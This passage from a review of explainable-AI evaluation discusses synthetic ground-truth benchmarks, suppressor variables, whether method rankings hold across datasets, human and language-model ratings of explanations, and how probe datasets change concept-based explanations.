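CLEVR-XAI applies this to computer-rendered scenes of simple solid shapes. The model answers questions about a scene, and according to the review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the makers chose the questions so that they would know which objects matter. For the question "What colour is the cube?", the answer key would be the cube. A correct answer is good evidence that the model used the cube, unless the sphere next to it has the same colour. The model may also have to use the other objects to rule them out as cubes.

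In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed circles, squares and triangles, some filled and some empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes have the same mix of backgrounds, and the models reach about 99% accuracy. Domeniconi and colleagues conclude that attributing a model's prediction to the background is "definitely an error".

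The argument rules out a model that classifies by background alone, but it doesn't show that the model uses the whole shape, since one corner may be enough to tell a triangle from a circle. The model may also use some of the background. To detect the outline of a square, for example, it has to compare the pixels just inside the square with those just outside.

Planting a feature can also leave a second clue to the class. The software package *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026), which generates time series with planted features, comes with a warning that a model may exploit differences between the classes that the researcher created by accident. Suppose each series has 100 points of random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In one class, the researcher adds a bump that raises 20 of the points by 2. In the other, the researcher adds an oscillation that averages to zero. If the researcher then shifts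 every series to have a mean of zero, the other 80 points average about −0.4 in the first class and about zero in the second. Chance moves that average by only about 0.05, so a model can tell the classes apart using only the points outside the planted window.

The example dataset in Baer's paper combines a bump, an oscillation and standardised values, so it has this flaw if the package standardises each series separately. A model trained on it could be highly accurate without using the bump.

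### Birds with removable parts

FunnyBirds avoids the argument from accuracy by measuring the model's own response. According to Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, its images show computer-generated birds with interchangeable beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings, and each of 50 species has its own combination. The importance of a part is the model's output for the whole bird minus its output for the same bird without that part:

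g = f(bird) − f(bird without the part)

When the program removes a wing, it draws the background that the wing would have covered. The training set also already includes birds with missing parts, so the resulting images aren't unfamiliar to the model, unlike those from a deletion test on photographs. If the model ignores the beak and relies on the tail, the answer key will reflect that.

Redundant parts still cause problems, as repeated praise does in film reviews. Suppose a model can recognise a species by either its beak or its tail. Its output is 0.98 for the whole bird, 0.97 without the beak, 0.97 without the tail and 0.10 without both. The answer key scores each part by how much the output drops when only that part is removed, so each gets 0.01. Shapley averaging over the same four outputs gives each part 0.44. Both calculations describe the model correctly, but a benchmark that uses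 the first as its key will mark the second as wrong.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti extended the approach to black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, to time series that trace the outline of each silhouette, and to tables. They compared explanations with the answer key using a similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match. On silhouettes, the scores ranged only from 0.29 for LIME to 0.38 for Integrated Gradients and a related method. On a second measure, which tests how well an explanation separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, LIME instead beat Integrated Gradients by 0.93 to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. LIME did well on this measure because it scores whole patches, which separate the bird from the background, but it was poor at telling the bird's parts apart.

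For time series, RISE, which hides random stretches of the input, had the best similarity score, 0.52. SHAP scored 0.007, possibly because it treated each of up to 1,251 time points as an independent feature. The model performed much worse here than on silhouettes (an F1 score of 0.63 against 0.89), which would invalidate an answer key based on the design of the data but not one based on the model's responses.

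### Tables made from a formula

For tables, the same study generated three columns with values from 0 to 1 and labelled each row by whether

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

exceeds 0.6. A table has no parts to remove, so the importance of a column is the change in the trained network's output when that column falls by 0.01.

Plain gradients scored highest, with a similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.64 for Integrated Gradients, 0.60 for SHAP and 0.56 for LIME. This was almost inevitable, because gradients and the answer key both measure the effect of a very small change. At (1, 1, 1), the formula gives 0.875. Lowering x₁ to 0.99 barely changes this total, but lowering it to 0 reduces the total to 0.375 and reverses the label. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are designed to capture the larger change, so they score lower against the key.

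Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, used formulas differently. Each generated table has 20 columns, only five or six of which affect the label, and the formula serves as the answer key. Katakam measured, among other things, the share of an explanation's total score that goes to the irrelevant columns. The last row, added here for comparison, gives that share if all 20 columns had equal scores.

| Method | Linear formula | Curved formula | Formula with interactions |
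|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 6.6% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| SHAP | 16.0% | 40.9% | 49.6% |
| LIME | 17.2% | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 24.5% | 45.3% | 52.6% |
| Gradient times input | 29.9% | 46.1% | 53.6% |
| Equal scores | 75% | 75% | 70% |

AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, is a form of gradient times input that keeps only the directions in which the model's gradients tend to point across the training set. The answer key for the two harder formulas is also gradient times input, but it uses the formula's gradient rather than the model's.

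The networks may really have used the irrelevant columns. On the two harder tables, they classified 100% of the training rows correctly but only about 85% of new rows. Katakam attributes the gap to random noise in the labels, which no model could predict. But a network that fits every noisy training label must have memorised some of the noise, and irrelevant columns can help it tell the memorised rows apart. If that happened here, an explanation that gives those columns no credit describes the formula well but the network poorly. Katakam scores only correctly classified test rows, but that doesn't rule this out, because the network applies the same weights to those rows.

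### A column that helps without predicting anything

Even a perfect model can rely on a column that has no relation to the label. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses an example that Stefan Haufe and others introduced in 2014. The label is a signal z, which is 1 or −1. One instrument records the signal plus noise, so x₁ = z + noise. A second records only that noise, so x₂ = noise. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly.

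| Label | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

A model that used only the sign of x₁ would get the second and third rows wrong. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, x₁ alone gives 84% accuracy, x₂ alone gives 50%, which is chance, and the two together give 100%. This makes x₂ a suppressor variable. If the second instrument recorded the noise at a third of its strength, the best model would be x₁ − 3x₂, which gives x₂ the larger weight.

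Most explanation methods give x₂ some credit. For the first row, (3, 2), the gradient is (1, −1). With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and SHAP with independent averaging both give (3, −2). The nearest point on the model's decision boundary is (2.5, 2.5), so a counterfactual explanation changes both columns by the same amount. Wilming and colleagues show that conditional averaging doesn't remove the credit that SHAP gives to x₂. Removal measures can't be used to decide whether the credit is a mistake, because they also rate x₂ as important.

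A few methods do give x₂ a score of zero. One scores each column by its covariance with the model's output. In the example the output equals z, so the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The methods that succeed all use statistics of the training data, whereas a gradient depends only on the model and the input.

Wilming and colleagues regard credit for x₂ as an error. Under their definition, a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They argue that people assume this association when they hear that a feature is important, and that a pathologist who trusted an explanation crediting a feature without it might form false beliefs about a disease. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) likewise accepts that a suppressor can reduce a model's errors, but denies that it explains how the inputs relate to the label.

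On the other reading, crediting x₂ is faithful, since the model's accuracy would fall from 100% to 84% without it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives a medical example where both readings are useful. A disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model corrects for age, so an explanation that credits age helps someone checking the model but misleads a researcher looking for causes of the disease.

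The definition based on association also has a problem with features that matter only in combination. Suppose the label depends on whether two fair coin flips match. Neither flip alone is associated with the label, so neither can count as important under this definition, although together they determine the label completely. Statistics computed on one feature at a time can't distinguish either flip from a suppressor, which also has no association with the label on its own. *cc-Shapley* (2026) discusses a similar case and argues that measuring the joint importance of features requires causal knowledge of how the data arose.

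The answer depends on what the explanation is for, as does the choice between independent and conditional averaging, and no experiment can settle either. The second reading is the right one for this literature's questions about faithfulness. A benchmark that penalises any credit given to suppressors tests whether a method can reveal what predicts the label.

### Explanation methods against an edge detector

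Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built image datasets around suppressors. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, on a noisy background. There are four tasks:

- In the linear task, the image contains either a T near the top left or an L near the bottom right.
- The multiplicative task uses the same positions, but the shape multiplies the background instead of adding to it.
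- In the rigid task, the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR task, both shapes are always present, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the label depends on whether they match.

With three kinds of background (independent noise, smoothed noise and ImageNet photographs), this gives 12 datasets of 40,000 images each. Clark and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods on up to three types of model, all with at least 80% accuracy. For comparison, they included four maps that don't depend on the model: two from edge detectors, one of random scores and the image itself.

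The explanation methods often did not clearly outperform these four. On smoothed backgrounds, one of the edge detectors, a Laplace filter, beat nearly all of them in the rigid and XOR tasks. No method was best overall. Explanations of two networks with almost the same accuracy could also get very different scores. In the rigid task with smoothed noise, the fully connected network was 99.5% accurate and the convolutional network 100%, but explanations of the convolutional network matched the shapes much better.

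The edge detector succeeds partly because a smoothed background has no sharp edges, which makes the outline of the shape the easiest thing in the picture to find. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the shapes in the rigid task stand out unusually strongly. As with PageRank on graph motifs, a method can match the answer key without using the model.

Most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressors. Smoothing makes pixels outside the shape similar to pixels inside it, so a model can estimate the background from the surrounding pixels and subtract it, just as x₁ − x₂ subtracts the noise.

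The accuracy figures suggest that the models did so. In the linear task, logistic regression was 89.7% accurate with independent noise, when the shape made up 3% of the mixture, but 100% accurate with smoothed noise, when the shape made up only 2%. The surroundings probably made the difference, in which case a faithful explanation would have to credit them. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), whose *EXACT* platform includes these datasets, concede that models use suppressors in practice, but still count any credit given to suppressors as false.

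The XOR task also shows how hard it is to apply the definition consistently. Each shape is light as often as dark in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Clark and colleagues still include both shapes in the answer key, because they also count features that determine the label by construction.

Clark and colleagues try not to penalise a model that uses only part of a shape. One of their measures is the share of an explanation's total score that falls on the shapes, so an explanation that highlights a single block of the T can still get full marks. This solves the problem of partial use, but it also means a method can leave out most of what the model uses and still get full marks.

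### More realistic images, less certain answers

EXACT lets researchers upload an explanation method and compare its scores with those of established methods. The three image collections planned for it range from fully controlled to fairly realistic:

- The simplest has images of 8 by 8 pixels. Two blobs on the left carry the signal, and two at the top are a distractor unrelated to the label. They overlap in one corner, so the makers know exactly which pixels are suppressors and how strong they are.
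- The tetromino images contain suppressors too, but the makers don't specify them exactly.
- The most realistic uses brain scans of 1,007 healthy adults, with three to five artificial lesions added to each image. The model has to tell round lesions from irregular ones.

The brain scans look much more like a real medical problem, but their answer key is less reliable. It marks every lesion in an image, although a model could decide from just one because they are all of the same type. Real brain tissue also varies in ways nobody designed, and a model may use some of that variation to cancel out what lies beneath a lesion.

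Built-in answers can also give a method an advantage that it won't have on other data. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tested methods on the tetrominoes and the brain scans after tuning the methods' settings on separate images from the same datasets. If the tuning used the planted answers, a hospital couldn't repeat it on ordinary scans, which have no such answers.

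Some benchmarks arrange several unaltered photographs in a grid. An explanation for "dog" should highlight the square that contains the dog. In the review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the five benchmarks that researchers can adapt to their own images all use such grids. They are easy to make and some need no retraining, but their built-in answers are right only if the model finds evidence about dogs in the dog's square and nowhere else. A cat in the next square may count against "dog", in which case a faithful explanation would include it. One of the five avoids this by modifying the network so that the squares can't influence each other's classes, but the explanation is then of a different model from the original.

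Katakam also tested the five methods on two real tables, Adult and the Taiwanese credit table, by removing the columns each method ranked highest and retraining the network. The scores were all around 0.4 and differed by at most 0.010 within each table, far less than on the generated tables. The methods may be about equally good on these tables, or the test may be unable to distinguish them.

The benchmarks with built-in answers also give conflicting results. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found 32 explanation methods across the 16 benchmarks and no consensus on which was best, although some never came first. Two benchmarks included models designed to be explainable, whose built-in explanations should outperform those added afterwards, but in one of the benchmarks they did not. The reviewers suspect that this benchmark needs a more accurate model before its answer key can be trusted.

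## Does a ranking of methods on one dataset hold on another?

Studies that compared datasets found that a ranking of explanation methods on one often doesn't hold on another. This is a problem for a hospital that wants to explain a classifier's decisions about its own scans, because it can rarely check the methods against a known answer and will probably choose one that did well on ImageNet or another public dataset. The reasons rankings change are harder to establish, because the datasets usually differ in several ways at once.

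### Eight image datasets

Gevaert and colleagues tested 14 attribution methods on eight image datasets, with 256 correctly classified images from each. They used up to 13 measures, most of which remove or insert parts of the image, and checked whether each method did significantly better than a map of random numbers.

| Datasets | Image size | Network | Classes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | Two convolutional layers | 10 | Most methods beat the random map on nearly all measures |
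| SVHN (house numbers) | 32 × 32, colour | ResNet20 | 10 | DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients beat it on all measures |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32, colour | ResNet20 | 10 and 100 | Methods split into two groups with different strengths |
| ImageNet, Caltech-256 (objects), Places-365 (scenes) | 224 × 224, colour | ResNet18 | 256 to 1,000 | The same two groups |

One group consists of Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, which here scores image patches instead of single pixels. The other consists of DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients. DeepLIFT compares each network unit's activity with its activity on a reference image, and divides the difference in output among the pixels. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's results over several reference images, and Expected Gradients does the same for Integrated Gradients. On the CIFAR datasets and the large images, each group beat the other on some measures.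 This split doesn't show up on MNIST, where nearly every method appears to work.

The clearest reversal is between DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT, two closely related methods. DeepSHAP takes much more computing time, so it should give better explanations to justify its use. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of images for most measures. On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller, and on MNIST DeepLIFT did better on most images for almost every measure.

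The choice of images is unlikely to explain this. With 256 images, the standard error of a winning share is about three percentage points, so even 60% is more than three standard errors from a tie. But each dataset had only one network, and a second training run might have given a different margin.

Rankings also varied within each dataset. Gevaert and colleagues tested how consistently each measure ranked the methods from image to image. Most measures were fairly inconsistent, though less so on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A ranking for a whole dataset is therefore an average of rankings that differ between images, and a different mix of images could change it.

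### Is image size the reason?

Gevaert and colleagues suspect that the two groups differ because of granularity. Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP highlight regions, while the other three methods score individual pixels and produce fine, speckled maps. Image size affects how much this matters. ResNet18 reduces a 224-by-224 image to a 7-by-7 grid, so one cell of a Grad-CAM map covers 32 by 32 pixels, the size of a whole CIFAR image.

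Image size also affects what the measures test. One of them, IROF, is a deletion test that divides an image into about 100 segments and removes whole segments at a time. A segment has about eight pixels in MNIST and about 500 in ImageNet. Removing segments from small images is therefore nearly the same as removing pixels, and the two kinds of deletion score did correlate more strongly on small images. On large images they test different things, so a method can more easily do well on one and badly on the other.

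But size can't be the whole explanation. A CIFAR segment has about ten pixels, hardly more than an MNIST segment, yet the methods split into two groups on CIFAR. SVHN has the same image size, type of network and number of classes as CIFAR-10, but its results looked different. SVHN images show digits, like those in MNIST, so image content may also matter. The number of classes seems less important, since CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 gave the same pattern.

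One ImageNet result also fits poorly with the account based on granularity. In a worked example, Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most measures but lost clearly on IROF, where it should have an advantage because it highlights regions.

Moving from MNIST to CIFAR changes the image size, colour, content and network all at once. To separate these effects, one could enlarge MNIST digits to 224 by 224 pixels and train a ResNet18 on them. If the two groups appeared, this would suggest that using digits does not prevent the split, and that image size or architecture is more likely to explain the difference between the datasets.

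Gevaert and colleagues don't explain why DeepLIFT beats DeepSHAP on MNIST, but the reference images may be part of the reason. If DeepSHAP compares a 4 with other digits, it can assign importance to background pixels where those digits have ink. Those attributions may be correct, but they will hardly raise DeepSHAP's score on a removal test that changes black pixels only slightly.

### Why tables looked easier

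SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular methods, can fail on any kind of data. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, as both of these are. A method is complete if its scores sum to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate parts, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own part.

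The theorem concerns a user who sees a feature's score and wants to know how the model responds when that feature changes a little. If the model can be any reasonably flexible function, such as a neural network, the score alone can't guarantee better answers than guessing, because for any score and any local behaviour, there is a model that has both.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model A outputs x. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily to 1 at x = 1. Both outputs are 1 higher than at the baseline, so completeness gives x a score of 1 in both models. But raising x a little further increases A's output and lowers B's. The gradient at x = 1 distinguishes the models (1 for A, −2 for B), although it gives no information about what happens further away.

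This is a worst-case result, and models like B may rarely arise in real training. So Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten training runs for each. They checked whether an attribution could predict if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if changing the feature would move the output by an unusually large amount. They found the true answers by varying the feature by up to 10% of its range and running the model on each altered input.

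SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 every method was close to random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues think the networks trained on tabular data may be simple enough for a gradient to describe them well.

The comparison between tables and images isn't fair, though. For the images, each test used only ten randomly chosen pixels. Changing one of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values by 10% usually has almost no effect, so the correct answer may depend on differences in output too small to matter. The study also had to calculate SHAP differently for images, by hiding groups of pixels. The result shows that questions about single pixels are hard to answer, but not that images are hard to explain.

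MNIST is the dataset on which most methods beat a random map in Gevaert's study, but it is also one of the datasets on which every method failed here. How easy a dataset is for explanation methods depends on what the researcher tests.

### More features, more disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied whether explanation methods agree with each other, which can be measured without knowing the correct explanation. They compared six methods on COMPAS, German Credit, AG News and ImageNet. One of their measures, rank agreement, is the share of the top k features that appear at the same position in both explanations.

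The methods disagreed more on German Credit, with 20 features, than on this version of COMPAS, with seven. They disagreed even more on AG News, where rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more features allow more possible rankings.

Part of this trend comes from the measure. Two random rankings of n features put the same feature at a given position with probability 1/n, so rank agreement by chance is 0.14 for seven features, 0.05 for 20 and 0.02 for the 44 words of a typical AG News text. Methods with equally little in common would therefore appear to disagree more on data with more features. A comparison between datasets should subtract the chance level, or at least report it.

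On ImageNet, agreement between explanation methods depends heavily on what counts as a feature. The correlation between the rankings from LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions of each photograph, was 0.90. For Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, it was 0.001. The methods also differ, so the choice of feature doesn't explain the whole gap, but a single figure for disagreement on ImageNet would be misleading.

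Some patterns carried over between the two tables. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, while methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The pairs differ because only the second multiplies by the input or by its distance from a baseline. The division was weaker on AG News, where plain gradients and gradient times input shared 61% of their top 11 words.

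The dataset alone doesn't determine how much explanation methods disagree. Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement for neural networks was similar to or greater than disagreement for logistic regression on the same table. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control the amount of disagreement when they train a model.

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on three types of model and 32 datasets with between 4 and 1,776 features. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its mean and records the change in output. Pereira and colleagues conclude that dataset complexity affects explanation quality more than model accuracy does.

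Their strongest evidence is a correlation of 0.71 between the number of features and a complexity score, which is higher when an explanation spreads credit over more features. If pᵢ is feature i's share of the total credit, the score is

C = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

The score reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n features get equal credit. This maximum is 1.39 for 4 features and 7.48 for 1,776, so some correlation between the score and the number of features is built in. Dividing the score by ln n would give every dataset the same maximum and show whether explanations really are more diffuse for datasets with many features.

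For the other measures, the correlations were weak to moderate, and explanations scored worse as the number of features grew. The computing budget could explain some of this decline. LIME and Kernel SHAP each fitted a linear model to 200 altered copies of the input regardless of the number of features, which is plenty for estimating the weights of four features but far too few for 1,776.

Pereira and colleagues also provide the best evidence here that a ranking can hold. They sorted their results into ten bands of model accuracy and split each band into cases that all three models got right and cases that all three got wrong. In all 20 groups, LIME's explanations changed less than Kernel SHAP's when the input changed slightly. On a measure of faithfulness, feature ablation came first in all 20, and Kernel SHAP beat LIME in 19.

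However, each group averages over several datasets, which could hide a reversal on one of them. Pereira and colleagues also acknowledge that feature ablation leads because the measure works much as the method does, by changing features and recording the effect. On a second measure of faithfulness, a deletion test, the three methods scored almost the same. A ranking can be the same on every dataset because a method and a measure share a procedure, so consistency alone doesn't show that the method is better.

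### When people use the explanations

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured whether explanations help people predict a network's decisions. Their 1,150 participants saw example images with the network's predictions, in most cases with heatmaps, and then predicted its output on new images without heatmaps. The usefulness score is the participants' accuracy divided by that of people who never saw a heatmap, so a score above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

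Each of the three tasks had its own network. The first network, trained on biased data, told huskies from wolves by the background. The second distinguished two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third classified two kinds of fox from ImageNet and often confused them. Bold figures mark results significantly better than those with no explanation.

| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes (ImageNet) |
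|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covers patches of the image) | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The rankings on the first two tasks were practically unrelated (rank correlation −0.13). Grad-CAM scored highest for huskies and wolves and lowest for foxes, while plain gradients went from joint last to first. But none of the differences on the fox task was statistically significant, so the ranking there means little. SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly on two tasks.

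Grad-CAM's usefulness score fell from 1.34 for huskies and wolves to 1.10 for leaves because the leaf network was easier to predict without explanations. Averaged over the three test sessions, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted the network correctly about 83% of the time on both tasks. People without explanations were correct 62% of the time for huskies and wolves and 75% for leaves. With a baseline of 75%, even perfect predictions would give a usefulness of only about 1.33.

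Colin and colleagues found that the deletion test didn't predict which explanations would be useful, and some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores. They think the methods failed on foxes because a heatmap shows people where to look but not what to look for. Highlighting the snow is enough if a network relies on snow, but if it relies on the shape of a fox's ears, a highlighted ear doesn't tell people which shape goes with which fox. Methods were also less useful when the regions they highlighted looked similar in the two classes, which fits this explanation.

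The usefulness of heatmaps would then depend on the pair of classes. ImageNet also contains classes that look nothing like each other, and heatmaps might work well for those, so the fox result may not hold for ImageNet as a whole.

The same automatic score for counterfactual explanations may also reflect different things on different tabular datasets. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals from datasets about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and compared the ratings with seven automatic scores.

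On the mushroom table, several scores correlated negatively with the ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64. On the obesity table, the correlations were mostly positive, and the notable ones were between 0.37 and 0.52. Diversity, which measures how unrelated the changed features are to each other, is in both groups, so its correlation changed sign. With 30 explanations per table, even the weakest values in the two ranges are almost three standard errors apart, so chance probably doesn't explain the change.

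It is less certain which table's raters preferred diverse changes. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small, simple changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity. But 1 was the best rating and 4 the worst, and they don't mention reversing the scale before the analysis. If they didn't, the preferences were the other way round. Either way, the two tables' raters had opposite preferences, so a method that scores well on diversity could please people on one table and disappoint them on the other.

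When Liedeker and colleagues combined the three tables, the correlation between diversity and the overall rating was below 0.1 in absolute value. Anyone who saw only that figure would conclude that diversity doesn't matter to people. On the heart disease table, no correlation was significant, but with 25 explanations the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more.

### Ratings that hardly change

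The ratings in XAI-Arena, by contrast, seem to depend little on whether the dataset is generated or real. Fleischhauer and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate explanations on eight qualities using a seven-point scale. The averages for generated and real datasets differed by at most 0.41, and by 0.21 or less for seven of the eight qualities. The explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variation in faithfulness ratings. The role GPT-5.4 was told to take (developer, data scientist, manager or end user) accounted for about 71% of the variation in simplicity ratings.

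This could mean that explanation quality is stable across datasets, or that the rater doesn't notice when it changes. Several details favour the second, at least for faithfulness.

The prompt gives GPT-5.4 the explanation, the prediction and some of the input's values, but no way to run the model being explained. It also names the explanation method and the type of model, so GPT-5.4 could base its rating on what people have written about SHAP or logistic regression. The results fit this, since GPT-5.4 rated SHAP the most faithful method and logistic regression the most transparent model.

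The faithfulness ratings also correlated only weakly with scores from a deletion test on the models themselves (−0.13 overall, and practically zero for classification). Measures of stability correlated strongly with the ratings, at up to 0.75, but Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this may partly reflect SHAP being both more stable and more highly rated than LIME.

The comparison with human ratings shows some agreement, but all six explanations that people rated were about one customer of a telephone company, so it can't show whether people's ratings would change with the dataset. Other language models varied widely in how much they agreed with GPT-5.4. In ratings of simplicity, the correlation was 0.80 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.09 with Mistral Small 4.

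Swapping the labels would directly test whether a method's name affects its faithfulness rating. If a LIME explanation got a higher rating when the prompt called it SHAP, the rating would partly reflect the name. Random scores labelled "SHAP" would serve the same purpose as the random map in Gevaert's study.

Even with a sensitive rater, the average score across methods could stay the same from one dataset to another while the ranking changed. If SHAP scored 5 and LIME 3 on one dataset, and SHAP scored 3 and LIME 5 on another, the average would be 4 on both. Fleischhauer and colleagues don't report a ranking of methods for each dataset, so we can't tell from XAI-Arena whether rankings hold.

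### What a claim about several datasets needs

Showing that one method generally beats another requires enough datasets, because more images or rows from the same dataset only make the result for that dataset more precise. If two methods are equally likely to win on each dataset, one of them will win on all three datasets in a comparison a quarter of the time. With eight datasets, one method will win on all of them less than 1% of the time, and on at least seven about 7% of the time. These figures assume that the datasets are independent, which is doubtful for pairs such as MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

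The 32 tabular datasets that Pereira and colleagues used would be enough for a reasonable test. A method would have to win on about 23 of them to rule out luck. The test requires knowing which method won on each dataset, but the published results group the datasets by model accuracy.

Researchers also have to separate the effect of the data from the effects of anything else that changed with it. Where possible, they should use the same type of network, definition of a feature and baseline value on every dataset, and train several networks on each. They need to correct any measure whose chance level or maximum depends on the number of features. They also have to say which datasets their claim covers. Results from Gevaert's three large datasets might support a claim about photographs classified by ResNet18, but not one about chest X-rays.

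Gevaert and colleagues recommend testing methods on the data where people will use them. In their example, a pilot study of 64 images was enough to discard measures that ranked the methods inconsistently or duplicated another measure. They used the remaining measures to narrow the choice of method. A hospital could do the same by running removal tests on its own scans and classifier, but it would still have to decide which measure matters for its purpose. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored best on most of the measures left after the pilot, but DeepSHAP was clearly best on two, and a larger sample of images wouldn't have resolved this disagreement.

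## Can the data used to produce an explanation change what it says?

Some explanation methods need data after the model is trained, so changing that data can change the explanation even when the model stays the same. SHAP, for instance, fills in missing values from a sample of other rows, which is a more elaborate version of choosing black or white as the baseline for a pixel. Methods that name the parts of a model need a labelled dataset.

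### How to name a neuron

A neuron in an image classifier outputs numbers, and training does not attach words to them. To find a word for a neuron, researchers run a probe dataset, a collection of labelled images, through the trained model.

NetDissect uses photographs in which people have outlined the objects. It finds the regions where a neuron responds most strongly and compares them with the outlines for each concept, such as "horse". The score for each concept is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. NetDissect names the neuron after the highest-scoring concept and counts a score above 0.04 as a strong response.

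TCAV represents a concept as a direction in a model's internal features rather than as a single neuron. To find the direction for "dog", researchers train a linear classifier on those features to tell photographs with a dog from photographs without one. The classifier's weights give the direction, called the concept vector. TCAV then measures how the model's output changes when the features move along that vector.

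A simpler method fits a logistic regression that predicts the model's output from the concepts labelled in each photograph, without using the model's internals. The concepts with the largest weights are the explanation.

### One scene classifier, two probe datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied all three methods to one network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They ran each method twice, once with the 19,733 photographs in ADE20k and once with the 10,103 in Pascal.

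The regression explained the prediction "hockey arena" with the labels grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when it used ADE20k, and with plaything and road when it used Pascal. For corn fields, the ADE20k labels were field, plant, sky and streetlight, while the Pascal labels included tyre, dog and water. The ADE20k lists are more plausible but not necessarily more faithful, because the lists from both datasets reflect correlations between labels and predictions in a particular set of photographs.

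NetDissect named 123 neurons with both datasets, and 60 of them got very different names. (The paper's appendix gives 69, perhaps because someone has to judge which names are similar.) Only the first two of the five neurons in the table count as having similar names.

| Neuron | Name from ADE20k | Score | Name from Pascal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 435 | Runway | 0.07 | Airplane | 0.19 |
| 318 | Computer | 0.08 | Television | 0.25 |
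| 239 | Pool table | 0.07 | Horse | 0.17 |
| 257 | Tent | 0.04 | Bus | 0.28 |
| 384 | Washer | 0.04 | Bicycle | 0.20 |

One possible reason is that neuron 239 responds to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues largely rule this out, because only seven of the 69 neurons scored above 0.04 for both of their names. But the score depends on how common a concept is. If the regions of strong response make up 1% of the total image area and horses cover 0.02%, the neuron's score for "horse" can't exceed 0.02, even if the neuron responds to every horse. Some neurons may therefore respond to both concepts but fail the check because one of them is rare in each dataset.

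For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors learned from ADE20k and Pascal for each of 32 concepts. The mean cosine similarity was about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity between two random directions in this network's 512-dimensional feature space typically differs from 0 by about 0.04, so the vectors were hardly more alike than random ones. Yet each concept was learnable in both datasets, as a photograph with the concept outscored one without it 92% of the time on average in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal.

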